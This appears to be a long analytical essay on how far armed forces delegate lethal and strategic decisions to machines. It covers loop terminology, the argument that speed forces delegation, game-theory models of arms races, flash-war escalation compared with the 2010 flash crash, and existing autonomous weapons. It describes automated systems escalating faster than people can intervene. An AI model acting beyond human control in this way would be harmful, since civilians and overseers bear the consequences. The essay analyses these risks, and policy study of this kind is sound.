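# Delegating Lethal and Strategic Decisions to Machines

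## Kinds of military decision and degrees of delegation

Armed forces delegate a decision to a machine when they authorize it to make a choice that a person would otherwise make, and that choice takes effect without a further human decision. They have done this for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service on US Navy ships in 1980, can search for an incoming missile, evaluate the threat, track it, fire and check for a hit with no input from the crew during the engagement. More than twenty other states have adopted it, according to Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

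For most of that time, such weapons shot at missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. Some newer software makes or prepares lethal decisions, meaning decisions to use force against a particular target or group of targets when people may die as a result. Governments are also arguing about its role in strategic decisions, which change the course of a conflict between states by starting, escalating or ending a war, or by using nuclear weapons. They disagree about how much to delegate, and they often use the same words to mean different things. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" are. Saying that a machine "decides" means only that its output settles the matter, and doesn't imply that the machine understands it.

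### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the steps that lead to a strike the "kill chain" or the "detect-to-engage" sequence (CNAS 2021). NATO doctrine divides it into many small steps, but seven are enough to follow one attack. Suppose an air force wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar.

Someone first has to detect the radar. Satellites, drones and listening posts collect more than analysts can look at, and the US programme Project Maven uses image-recognition software to find and track objects in this material. Someone then has to identify whether a vehicle is the radar or a lorry with a dish on the roof. Software can help by matching its shape or emissions against stored profiles. Next, the staff choose among the possible targets by ranking how much each contributes to the enemy's operations, and software reportedly helps with that as well.

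Judging legality and expected harm takes two tests. The radar must be a lawful military objective, and the expected civilian deaths and damage must not be excessive relative to the military advantage (the proportionality rule). A commander then authorises the attack. Before striking, the crew makes a last check, which NATO calls "positive identification", that the target is the one the staff approved. After the strike, someone assesses the damage and whether a second strike is needed. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the same steps follow in quick succession, often within a single cell, and the legal check and the authorisation become one decision.

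A force could in principle delegate any one of these steps to a machine. Sari finds automation at every stage of the cycle, though no existing system performs all of target selection. Some steps are harder to automate than others. Judging whether an intelligence source is credible, for instance, is hard to reduce to a formula.

People and machines can divide the work of attacking a radar in different ways. If a pilot picks out a radar and fires a homing missile at it, the machine performs only the strike. If Maven flags the vehicle for an analyst, software has detected it and perhaps identified it, and people do the rest. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, does much more. It circles over a set area, listens for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent before impact, the drone breaks off. People still decide beforehand that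 hostile radars are lawful targets, which signatures count as hostile, how close the match must be, and where the drone may search.

Operators cannot weigh the harm to bystanders before the drone picks a target, because one radar may stand in a desert and the next beside a clinic. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), by Sari's account, wants operators to finish verifying the target before launch and holds that nobody may leave legal assessments to a machine. Sari replies that operators cannot fully verify the target before launching a weapon that finds its own, because the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack. If that is right, a force that delegates the choice of target also delegates part of the legal check, whether it means to or not. It can leave the machine little to judge by narrowing the search area, the time and the list of permitted targets.

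### Tactical, operational and strategic decisions

Military writers sort decisions by level. A tactical decision concerns a single engagement, such as whether to fire at a particular radar now. An operational decision concerns a campaign, as when a commander decides to attack air defences along one stretch of coast before airfields, and assigns the aircraft. A strategic decision concerns the conflict itself, such as a government's decision to go to war.

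Decisions at different levels affect one another. NATO's political council defines which sets of targets may enter the targeting process, so every tactical choice of target depends on a strategic one. Tactical decisions can also have strategic effects. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst writing in a collection from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), considers an attack that cuts every link between an enemy's leaders and their forces. It may bring an advantage in the battle but make the war harder to end, since leaders who cannot reach their troops cannot order them to stop. A machine with purely tactical authority could carry out such an attack. Scharre thinks national leaders should keep complete control over going to war, and control over escalation and ending a war.

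### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe how much a human still does by the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack a specific target until a person has selected and authorised it. With a human on the loop, the machine can attack without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets, and nobody can intervene in time.

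The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first national policy on the subject, does not use the word "loop", although people often trace these phrases to it. It defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone switches it on, can choose and attack targets with no more input from a human operator. This included human-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only those targets or groups of targets that a human operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches autonomous weapons with "out of the loop", supervised with "on the loop" and semi-autonomous with "in the loop". The Department's 2023 revision dropped "human" before "operator", but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, it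 defines an operator as a person.

The term "in the loop" can suggest more human control than there is. A fire-and-forget missile qualifies because a person chose its target, although it completes the attack by itself once fired. The term also doesn't specify how carefully the person looked before approving, a gap that advocates of "meaningful human control" want to close. Similarly, a supervisor with half a second to react is formally "on the loop" but for practical purposes out of it.

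The degree of delegation depends on how a force uses a weapon, and only partly on the hardware. A sailor normally controls the Phalanx directly but can switch it to automatic. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition, normally attacks a target assigned by the operator. The manufacturer says the customer's own policy determines whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find that target.

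Even senior officers can misunderstand the policy. In 2021 a US Army colonel who worked on requirements for counter-drone weapons said that policy required him to keep a human in the decision cycle. He was "simply wrong", wrote Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) for dropping the loop vocabulary for autonomous weapons, because speakers mix up two levels of decision. A human always authorises the mission and sends the forces at the operational level, but may or may not approve each shot at the tactical level.

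A recent exchange supports Horowitz's point. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg's reporters saw it, and their story on NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a contrast between today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, and future systems, in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. This would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. Asked about it, an official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Only the second assurance is about individual shots, and it covers the AI the Department uses now, not future systems.

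### Automation, advice and authority given in advance

Not everything a military machine does by itself is delegation in this sense. An autopilot holds a course that somebody chose. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists planning the path to a refuelling aircraft and predicting which engine part will fail next among the many uses of software that critics lump together with killer robots. A mistake in one of these physical or clerical tasks can still kill, but the machine doesn't decide whom to attack. Allen's CSIS article cites a Pentagon official who wanted hypersonic missiles to use AI to optimise their flight, which would make them more autonomous in an everyday sense without changing who chooses the target. Even a landmine, which kills without a human decision at that moment, falls outside most definitions because it reacts to pressure or proximity without making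 any comparison.

The line between decision support and delegation is harder to maintain. A decision-support system gathers information, proposes targets or ranks options for a person who formally decides. Examples include Maven and Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly cross-checks telephone, imagery and location data before it flags a possible target. By definition, at least one human decision must come between the software's output and any explosion. Wood and colleagues see a particular danger in programs that nominate targets, because people can hand over the weighty part of the job while still signing off on the decision, so that formally they have delegated nothing.

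Pre-delegation is authority granted in advance, to subordinates or to a machine, to act when stated conditions are met. A captain who orders the Phalanx into automatic mode has decided, before any missile appears, that the gun may fire at whatever fits its criteria. A Ukrainian firm, TAF Drones, sells a "last mile" module that can carry an attack through after jamming has cut the operator's link, so an operator who fits one has authorised in advance a strike that nobody will be able to call off. When commanders pre-delegate to people, a lieutenant who sees the conditions met by something they were plainly not meant to cover, such as a stray fishing boat, can hold fire and ask. A machine cannot do this unless its designers provided for it.

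### What makes a decision delegable

Five features bear on whether a decision is a fit candidate for delegation.

Militaries mention the time available more than any other factor in how much to delegate. Phalanx operators switch to automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track and engage. But the time available depends partly on earlier choices. Scharre recounts that nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that their forces could survive a first strike and still respond. A government with such forces has less need to respond immediately.

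Reversibility is the chance to stop or undo the action. Some guns that defend against rockets and mortar shells let an operator view the incoming projectile on a screen and cancel the shot, whereas Horowitz imagines an AI-guided air-to-air missile that nobody can overrule after launch. The scale of harm includes both the deaths from a single mistake and the number of times the mistake can recur, since identical copies of the software will tend to repeat it.

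Dependence on context is how much the right answer depends on things that sensors miss or designers did not foresee. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working well. In the UNODA collection, Neil Davison of the ICRC similarly argues that an operator may be able to predict well enough what a stationary weapon will do if it has one task, one type of target, simple surroundings and a supervisor. Predictions are much less reliable for a weapon that roams widely for a long time, unsupervised, against several kinds of target.

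Last, someone may have to answer for the decision. Davison holds that people bear the legal duties in an attack and cannot transfer those duties or their accountability to a machine. Horowitz agrees that a person must be accountable and thinks that person is the commander who authorised the mission, even for a future aircraft that finds and shoots down enemy bombers by itself. Davison is less sure that a person can always be held accountable, because someone who launches a weapon without knowing when or where it will attack may lack the knowledge or intent that criminal law requires.

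Here is how the features fall in four cases. The entries are rough judgements, and the times in particular vary with circumstances.

| Decision | Time available | Reversibility | Harm from a mistake | Dependence on context | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting an incoming missile | Seconds | None after firing | Usually slight; grave if the object is an airliner | Low on the open sea, higher in busy airspace | The commander who activated the system |
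| Striking a person who may be surrendering | Seconds to minutes | None | One life, or a few | Very high | Whoever orders or carries out the attack |
| Ordering a retaliatory air campaign | Hours to weeks | Partial: leaders can halt it but cannot recall the enemy's reply | Hundreds or thousands of lives, perhaps a wider war | Very high, and largely political | The national leadership |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Minutes if warheads are on the way | None | Up to millions of lives | Very high | The head of state or government |

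Delegating the decision to fire is easy to justify when a warship is defending itself against a missile. The ship may be lost if a human has to approve each shot, and on an empty sea little else flies at a warship as fast as a missile. The case for delegation is weaker when the same ship, with the same gun and software, is under a civilian air corridor.

Fewer lives depend on the possible surrender than on any other decision on the list, but delegation looks worse here than for the missile. The law protects fighters who are *hors de combat*, out of the fight through surrender or injury, and an attacker who sees that a target has this protection must call off the attack. The Harpy's designers could write a rule for a radar that stops transmitting, because silence is measurable, but recognising surrender requires judging what a person means. A man may raise his hands, drop a rifle, wave a shirt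 or crawl towards the enemy line, and any of these may also be a trick or an accident. Horowitz wants the US military to field more autonomy, but even he finds it easier to imagine proven weapons against ships and aircraft than a weapon that judges whether an individual is a combatant. In 2012 the Department of Defense made a similar distinction when it allowed supervised autonomous weapons for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select humans as targets.

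The usual argument for delegation does not apply to the air campaign, because leaders have time to decide. Staff may well use software to draft target lists and estimate losses, and individual weapons may have some autonomy, but the order to attack depends on what the government wants from the enemy and how the enemy will interpret the attack.

These features conflict most sharply in nuclear launch decisions, where there may be very little time to decide and the other considerations are especially serious. Governments have so far put those considerations ahead of speed. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects statements in favour of human control from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, and records that there are no agreed definitions or limits for the use of AI in nuclear operations. Horowitz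 accepts the phrase "in the loop" in this case, though he would retire it elsewhere.

Shortage of time is a reason to delegate a decision only if a mistake would be tolerable given the other four features, so the features cannot simply be added up.

### Can it, may it, will people accept it

Arguments about delegation most often go wrong by confusing three questions. The first is whether a machine can make a particular decision well, which testing can answer, though the answer changes as the technology does. The second is whether law and morality permit a machine to make the decision. The third is whether a society will accept a machine making it, and surveys and elections provide evidence about that.

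Whether a weapon reduces harm to civilians, whether it is morally acceptable, whether it is legal and whether the public will accept it are separate questions. In a 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated identification and engagement can let weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Someone who believes that people should make the judgement to kill could accept this argument and still object. A ministry's lawyers might clear a weapon that voters then refuse to tolerate, or voters might tolerate a bad one because nobody has told them about its errors.

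In a 2017 foreword to the UNODA papers, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, wrote that no technical barrier prevented states from deploying weapons that could target humans or operate near civilians, although there were arguably normative barriers. The lack of a technical barrier means that states could deploy such weapons, but not necessarily that the weapons would choose targets well.

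The Martens Clause, a provision in the treaties on the conduct of war, links the second question to the third. It says that people whom no specific rule covers are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". Davison invokes it against weapons that put the use of force beyond human control, and reports deep discomfort with them. Public revulsion can therefore count in an argument about what machines may decide, though it is not evidence of how well they decide.

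## The argument that speed forces delegation

The argument from shortage of time, the factor that militaries mention most, has three premises:

1. Some threats arrive faster than people can decide what to do about them.
2. When two forces fight, the one that decides faster wins.
3. Rivals will delegate decisions to machines in order to be faster.

So a state that wants to avoid defeat must delegate too.

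Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Work grants that a machine may make worse decisions than a person, but worries that its speed could outweigh that. The argument also depends on a premise missing from the list, that a state has no other way to gain time.

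### How long a person has

The first premise is true of some threats, most clearly of a missile attack on a warship. The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. Air bends radar waves slightly around this curve, so a radar can detect an object out to roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the object in metres. For illustration, a radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile hits the ship about 92 seconds later, and at 1,000 metres per second, about 28 seconds later.

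Now suppose ten missiles arrive together and one operator needs 15 seconds to approve each interception. The operator can approve six interceptions before the missiles hit in the slower case, and only one in the faster case. These counts ignore the interceptor's flight time. If interceptors average 900 metres per second and have to meet a missile at least two kilometres from the ship, the last useful approval in the slower case comes about 83 seconds after detection, which leaves time for five.

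So a ship that relies on its own radar will probably lose this fight if its crew approves each shot separately. An aircraft above the ship, with a radar at 3,000 metres, could in principle detect the same missiles from about 235 kilometres. That would give the crew 13 minutes against the slower missiles and almost four against the faster ones, while ten approvals take two and a half. The operator could also approve all ten interceptions with one decision, which keeps a person in the loop but means that no one reviews each target separately. Not every navy can keep a radar aircraft overhead, and a real attack may come from several directions at once. Still, whether there is "no time to decide" depends partly on the navy's choice of equipment and where it sends its ships.

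Automatic modes like the Phalanx's exist for this kind of attack, but Scharre said in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that militaries have not used them widely in conflicts. The case for them therefore rests more on such arithmetic than on a long combat record.

### Whether the faster side wins

The second premise is most plausible in a duel. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggests that an autonomous aircraft might be better at spotting and avoiding air defences, or at predicting an opponent's moves in a dogfight, and that many such small gains could speed up a whole campaign. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) adds that an aircraft that decides for itself avoids the delay that always occurs in remote piloting while signals travel to the operator and back.

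In most other military tasks, deciding takes up only part of the time. If a strike takes 40 minutes from detection to impact, and a commander's approval takes two of them, delegating the approval shortens the strike by 5 per cent. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that after software finds a mobile missile launcher, someone still has to pass its position to a weapon and the weapon has to get there, and by then the launcher may have moved. Fuel, ammunition and distance limit the pace of physical war but not of cyberattacks, which already run at machine speed, as Luisa Rodriguez notes in a summary of her interview with Scharre. The premise therefore holds best for cyberwar and for close combat between machines, and less well for campaigns.

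Speed also multiplies mistakes. Altmann and Sauer warn that weapons could destroy their own side's forces before anyone can step in, which gives commanders a selfish reason to keep people involved. Horowitz observed at a seminar, reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, that fighting at machine speed can lose a war sooner as well as win it sooner. Scharre thinks that, given the limits of AI in 2021, people and machines made the best decisions together, and that the machine's clearest advantage was speed. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the gap in quality may have narrowed or reversed for some tasks. If a machine decides better as well as faster, the case for delegating to it no longer depends on speed.

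"Speed" can also mean the pace at which a military buys and fields new technology. Pete Hegseth's 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name, uses the word in this sense. It includes the slogan "speed wins" and the judgement that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy calls for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and a military could meet that deadline while still requiring a person to approve every shot.

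The two kinds of speed affect each other, because a hurried programme may field a weapon before anyone knows how it fails. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow condition, and that condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech on the new strategy in which Hegseth listed barriers in testing and evaluation among the "operational risks" he wanted to remove. Some of those barriers may well be pointless paperwork, but a force that plans to let machines fire without approval needs more testing, because nobody will be there to catch an error before the machine fires.

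### Delegation as a game between rivals

Work supplied the third premise. According to Altmann and Sauer, he said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare, but that it might face a competitor more willing to delegate. NDTV reported that the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine also cites adversaries' AI as a reason US forces may need completely autonomous systems.

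If both sides reason this way, each side's precautions confirm the other's fears. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state makes itself safer in ways that make others less safe, and they respond. Part of the need for speed therefore comes from the rival's speed. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe this loop in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), where AI quickens the pace of war, people find it harder to keep up, and militaries come under more pressure to give machines control. So the premise that rivals will delegate is partly a prediction about how they will react to us.

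The problem can be illustrated with a simple game in which two states each choose whether to keep humans in their decisions or to delegate. Each cell gives State A's result first, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented, and *x* is what a state gets if only that state delegates.

| | B keeps humans | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans** | 3, 3 | 1, *x* |
| **A delegates** | *x*, 1 | 2, 2 |

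Suppose first that the faster side gains a large advantage, so *x* is 4. A then does better by delegating, whether B keeps humans (4 against 3) or delegates (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both delegate and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get by keeping humans. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the speed argument assumes.

Now suppose that delegating causes accidents, such as attacks on the wrong target or an unwanted war, and that these reduce *x* to 2.5. If B delegates, A should still delegate. But if B keeps humans, A now does better by keeping them too (3 against 2.5). Mutual restraint is now stable, meaning that neither side gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual delegation is also stable, so the result depends on what each state expects the other to do.

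Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B keeps humans. Keeping humans gives A an average payoff of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Delegating gives 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Keeping humans is therefore better for A only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A government that thinks there is a 50% chance its rival will keep humans will delegate, even though it would prefer that neither side delegated.

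The danger of two automated forces meeting also matters. If it lowers the result of mutual delegation from 2 to 1.5, A needs only a little over 50 per cent confidence. If it lowers the result below 1, keeping humans is better whatever B does, because being slower than a rival is then less bad than joining it in a fight that nobody controls. Most of the disagreement over the speed argument is about two quantities that nobody has measured, the advantage of delegating alone and the harm from delegating together.

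When *x* is 2.5, the rivals need assurance. Neither wants to exploit the other's restraint, so anything that makes restraint more believable helps, including published rules, observers at exercises and a record of doing what they announced. When *x* is 4, assurance doesn't help, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint can still gain by cheating. To be deterred, it has to expect to be caught. Say B's inspectors discover A's cheating with probability *q*, early enough for B to delegate too before A benefits. A then expects 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, which is less than 3 only if *q* is more than one-half.

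Verifying limits on autonomous weapons would be hard. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may differ by only a single software setting. The two look identical from outside, no state wants foreigners reading its weapons' code, and a cheat could change the setting back minutes after an inspection. Public descriptions can also be ambiguous. The British Ministry of Defence called its Taranis test drone "fully autonomous" while stating that its weapons would always be under human control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with a nuclear treaty of the 1980s that banned one Soviet missile and allowed another that looked the same. Inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement exists for an AI system.

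Altmann and Sauer propose a "glass box" in each weapon, a secure record of the data that passes between the weapon and its operators. After a suspected violation, a state would give the encrypted record to an international body. Such records could deter routine cheating, but an inquiry that reports months later can't stop a state from switching to autonomous mode at the start of a war. Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which rely more on openness than on agreed limits. In the game, these measures could be enough if accidents make being the only side to delegate unattractive, but they would be too weak if it brings a large advantage.

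Governments act on the payoffs they expect, which may be wrong. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people first overrate a new technology and later, when it has improved, underrate it. In the first phase, a government may believe that delegating alone is worth 4 when it is worth 2.5, and give up a stable arrangement for an advantage that doesn't exist. A failed exercise that becomes public could then do more to encourage restraint than a diplomatic promise, because it would lower the payoff governments expect from delegating alone.

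The game also treats delegation as a single choice, but a state makes many. A navy can automate the defence of its ships and keep people in charge of everything else. An automatic gun that only shoots down missiles close to the ship threatens a rival very little, so both sides can have one without either feeling less safe. The dilemma is much more severe for weapons that can attack.

### Other ways to gain time

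The argument from speed is hardest to answer when it is applied to defending a ship or a base. It doesn't extend to starting a war, because the side that starts a war chooses when to act. Scharre accepts automation for the immediate defence of ships, bases and vehicles, but treats its spread to wider areas of war as a different and more serious step.

Time pressure can still affect national leaders indirectly. Horowitz explains that leaders may adopt riskier arrangements, including pre-delegation, because they fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they never get to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. As a reason for doubt, he notes that nuclear-armed states already plan for a conventional war going badly, so a rapid defeat would not catch them wholly unprepared. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*,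 are more worried. They expect competition over AI to leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and note that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if the fear is mistaken.

Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike reduce the pressure to respond at once, so Horowitz's main prediction is that states confident in these "second-strike" forces are less likely to automate in dangerous ways. Protected communications also help, because a leader who expects to be cut off has a motive to hand over authority beforehand. Horowitz warns that this protection may fail where conventional and nuclear forces share the same command networks, because an attack on one could disable the other. He acknowledges that there is little evidence for any of this, as militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems.

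AI could increase or reduce the pressure to decide quickly. If it let a state track an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, it would weaken the forces that allow the enemy to wait. Horowitz doubts that it will soon do this at sea, where sensors have limited power and communicating underwater is difficult. Software that recognises an attack sooner would give people longer to think. In that case, the need for speed is a reason to automate detection and leave the decision to a person.

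People can also make decisions in advance. *Meaningful human command* (2023) responds to the worry that war is speeding up while human thought is not. It proposes "advance control directives", a form of pre-delegation in which people accept responsibility beforehand for what a weapon may do. In his interview, Scharre gave the example of an order to defend yourself without starting a war, which is hard to write down in advance. Soldiers can act sensibly on such a vague instruction, but he isn't sure that AI systems would. His interviewer replied that a modern language model, unlike older rule-based software, can take in context and be trained to be cautious. That is a good point, but even a system with good judgment would have to deal with an enemy system that its designers had never seen.

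Jamming provides a separate argument for autonomy, which people often confuse with the argument about speed. When a Ukrainian drone completes its attack after jamming has cut the link, the operator might have had several minutes to decide but no way to send the decision. A ship's crew under missile attack, by contrast, has a working connection to the gun but too little time. A jam-resistant radio would help the drone operator, as would an instruction for the drone to turn back when the signal fails, but faster thinking would not. That jamming makes autonomy useful for a drone does not show that decisions in general are too fast for people.

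### How automated forces can escalate together

A military can test its own weapons thoroughly and still not know how they will behave against an enemy's. Altmann and Sauer imagine a crisis in which two states have deployed swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. Each swarm has to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second or risk destruction. The software on one side mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame and fires. Apart from that error, both systems work as their designers intended. The other side's software correctly detects an attack and fires back, which the first side's software treats as confirmation of the original detection.

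Simple arithmetic shows why this can escalate out of control. Suppose each force answers an attack with 20 per cent more fire than it received. Each exchange, with one reply from each side, then multiplies the fire by 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44. After ten exchanges it is about 38 times its initial level. If both sides answer with 20 per cent less, the shooting dies out. But if one side answers with 20 per cent less and the other with 50 per cent more, the fighting still grows, because 0.8 × 1.5 is 1.2. Whether it grows depends on the product of the two responses, and each side knows only its own.

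People can escalate in the same way, but more slowly. If officers approve each reply and an exchange takes two minutes, ten exchanges take twenty minutes, and someone may have time to make a phone call. At two seconds per exchange, all ten are over in twenty seconds. Scharre points out that leaders might also struggle to stop such a war, because their forces would be acting faster than they could give orders. In cyberspace, where attacks take no time to arrive, Hendrycks and colleagues cite MonsterMind, a US cyber-defence programme that might one day have retaliated automatically. They argue that if several states had policies of automatic retaliation, a false alarm could become a full-scale war before anyone intervened.

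No two armies have yet fought in this way, so writers on the subject turn to the stock market. On 6 May 2010 an investment fund set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of US shares, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report, which says the program aimed for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This created a loop in which the sales raised the volume and the program responded by selling faster, according to *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), an economist's summary of the report. High-speed traders bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume again.

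Within 13 minutes the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and orders to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. Share prices then fell too. Mary Schapiro, the head of the US market regulator, told the Senate in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010) that the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in about five minutes and then regained 543 in a minute and a half. One stock that had opened above $40 traded at a penny.

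Kirilenko and colleagues examined the trades in the futures market and found that the high-speed traders had behaved much as they had on the three previous days. In an earlier version of the paper (2011), they concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The part of the episode that carries over best to war is that programs that had caused no trouble earlier in the week helped to produce a collapse when an unusual order arrived, and none of them had to malfunction.

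The safeguard that ended the fall would transfer poorly to military systems. The futures exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010), from the company that runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. Prices then recovered, although the fund's program went on selling for almost six more minutes, according to the trade publication FOW. The exchange could break the loop without switching off the program that had started it, because every trade in the contract had to pass through the exchange's computers.

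Warring states have no such exchange. Altmann and Sauer stress that no authority above them can enforce a pause, and Scharre says there is no way to call a timeout. A state could build a pause into its own weapons, but they would then sit idle while the enemy's kept firing. Market falls also tend to slow because low prices attract buyers, whereas losses in war often make people want to hit back. After the crash, the exchanges could undo some of the damage by cancelling trades in 326 securities, but deaths in war are irreversible.

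The analogy overstates the danger of war in one respect. A trading program can send orders all afternoon at almost no cost, but a swarm runs out of missiles and batteries, and most of a country's forces are too far away to join a fight that lasts for seconds. A "flash war", as Scharre calls it, is therefore most likely to begin in cyberspace or between forces already within range of each other. It might stop once it had used up the weapons on the spot. The governments would then have hours or days to decide what to do about the losses, unless they had delegated that decision too.

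## Weapons that select and attack targets themselves

Long before they had computers, armies used landmines, which explode without anyone choosing the victim. A soldier who lays a mine decides where to bury it and how much weight will set it off, but not whom it hits or when. It may explode under an enemy the next morning or a farmer ten years later. Most definitions of autonomous weapons exclude mines, but the user of a far more advanced weapon also gives up control over whom it hits and when.

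The ICRC explained how such weapons work in a 2021 statement, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website. Each weapon acts on a "target profile", a rough description of a kind of target, such as a radar signal or the shape of a vehicle. The user chooses the profile, the area and how long the weapon stays active, and something in the surroundings then triggers the attack.

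### What people fix beforehand

The crew of a ship with a Phalanx gun restricts the gun's automatic fire to fast objects closing on the ship at short range. Klare (2019) points out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* that the gun cannot search for enemies elsewhere, and someone is always there to take over.

The Patriot, a US missile system that defends areas on land, has two firing modes, according to John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with it for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the designers took the automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where aircraft also fly and mistakes are easier to make. The Army at first told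 crews not to use automatic mode, but changed its position after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

The Harpy, which hunts radars over a set area, can circle there for up to nine hours.

On many Ukrainian attack drones, the operator still finds the target and marks it in the camera image, and the software then keeps the drone pointed at it even if jamming cuts the link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that many of the country's drones have this "target lock", according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. He added that another reason for it is that a steep dive can break a drone's satellite connection.

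VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack, on a warehouse near the Russian-held village of Borysivka. Two pilots had already lost ordinary drones to jamming. A third pilot, Lipa, flew a Bumblebee drone while his navigator checked the camera image against a digital map. Lipa locked the target and flipped a switch. The drone lost contact near the ground but still hit the warehouse wall. Lipa had made the lethal decision moments earlier, so the drone only had to steer and keep recognizing the warehouse in its camera image.

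A drone can also search for a target by itself. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator who guides a drone to an area, where it finds and identifies the target alone. He worries about long flights, since an error during a 200-kilometre flight could send the drone against friendly troops or civilians. Much of the confusion about Ukraine comes from counting drones that search for targets together with drones that only finish an attack, which may look similar and carry similar computers.

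| Weapon | Target type | Area | Duration | What the machine settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Anything that sets off the trigger | One spot | Often until someone clears it | Whom it hits, and when |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Fast objects closing on the ship | The air near the ship | Until the crew switches modes | Which object is a threat, and when to fire |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Objects that fly like missiles | The zone it defends | While the mode is on and launchers are ready | Whether a track is a missile, and when to fire |
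| Harpy | Radars with listed signals | A search zone | Up to nine hours | Which radar, and when |
| Drone with target lock | One object the operator marked | Where that object is | The final approach | Steering, and keeping hold of the same object |
| Drone that searches | A category, such as "military truck" | A neighbourhood or a road | As long as it can fly | Which object, and when |

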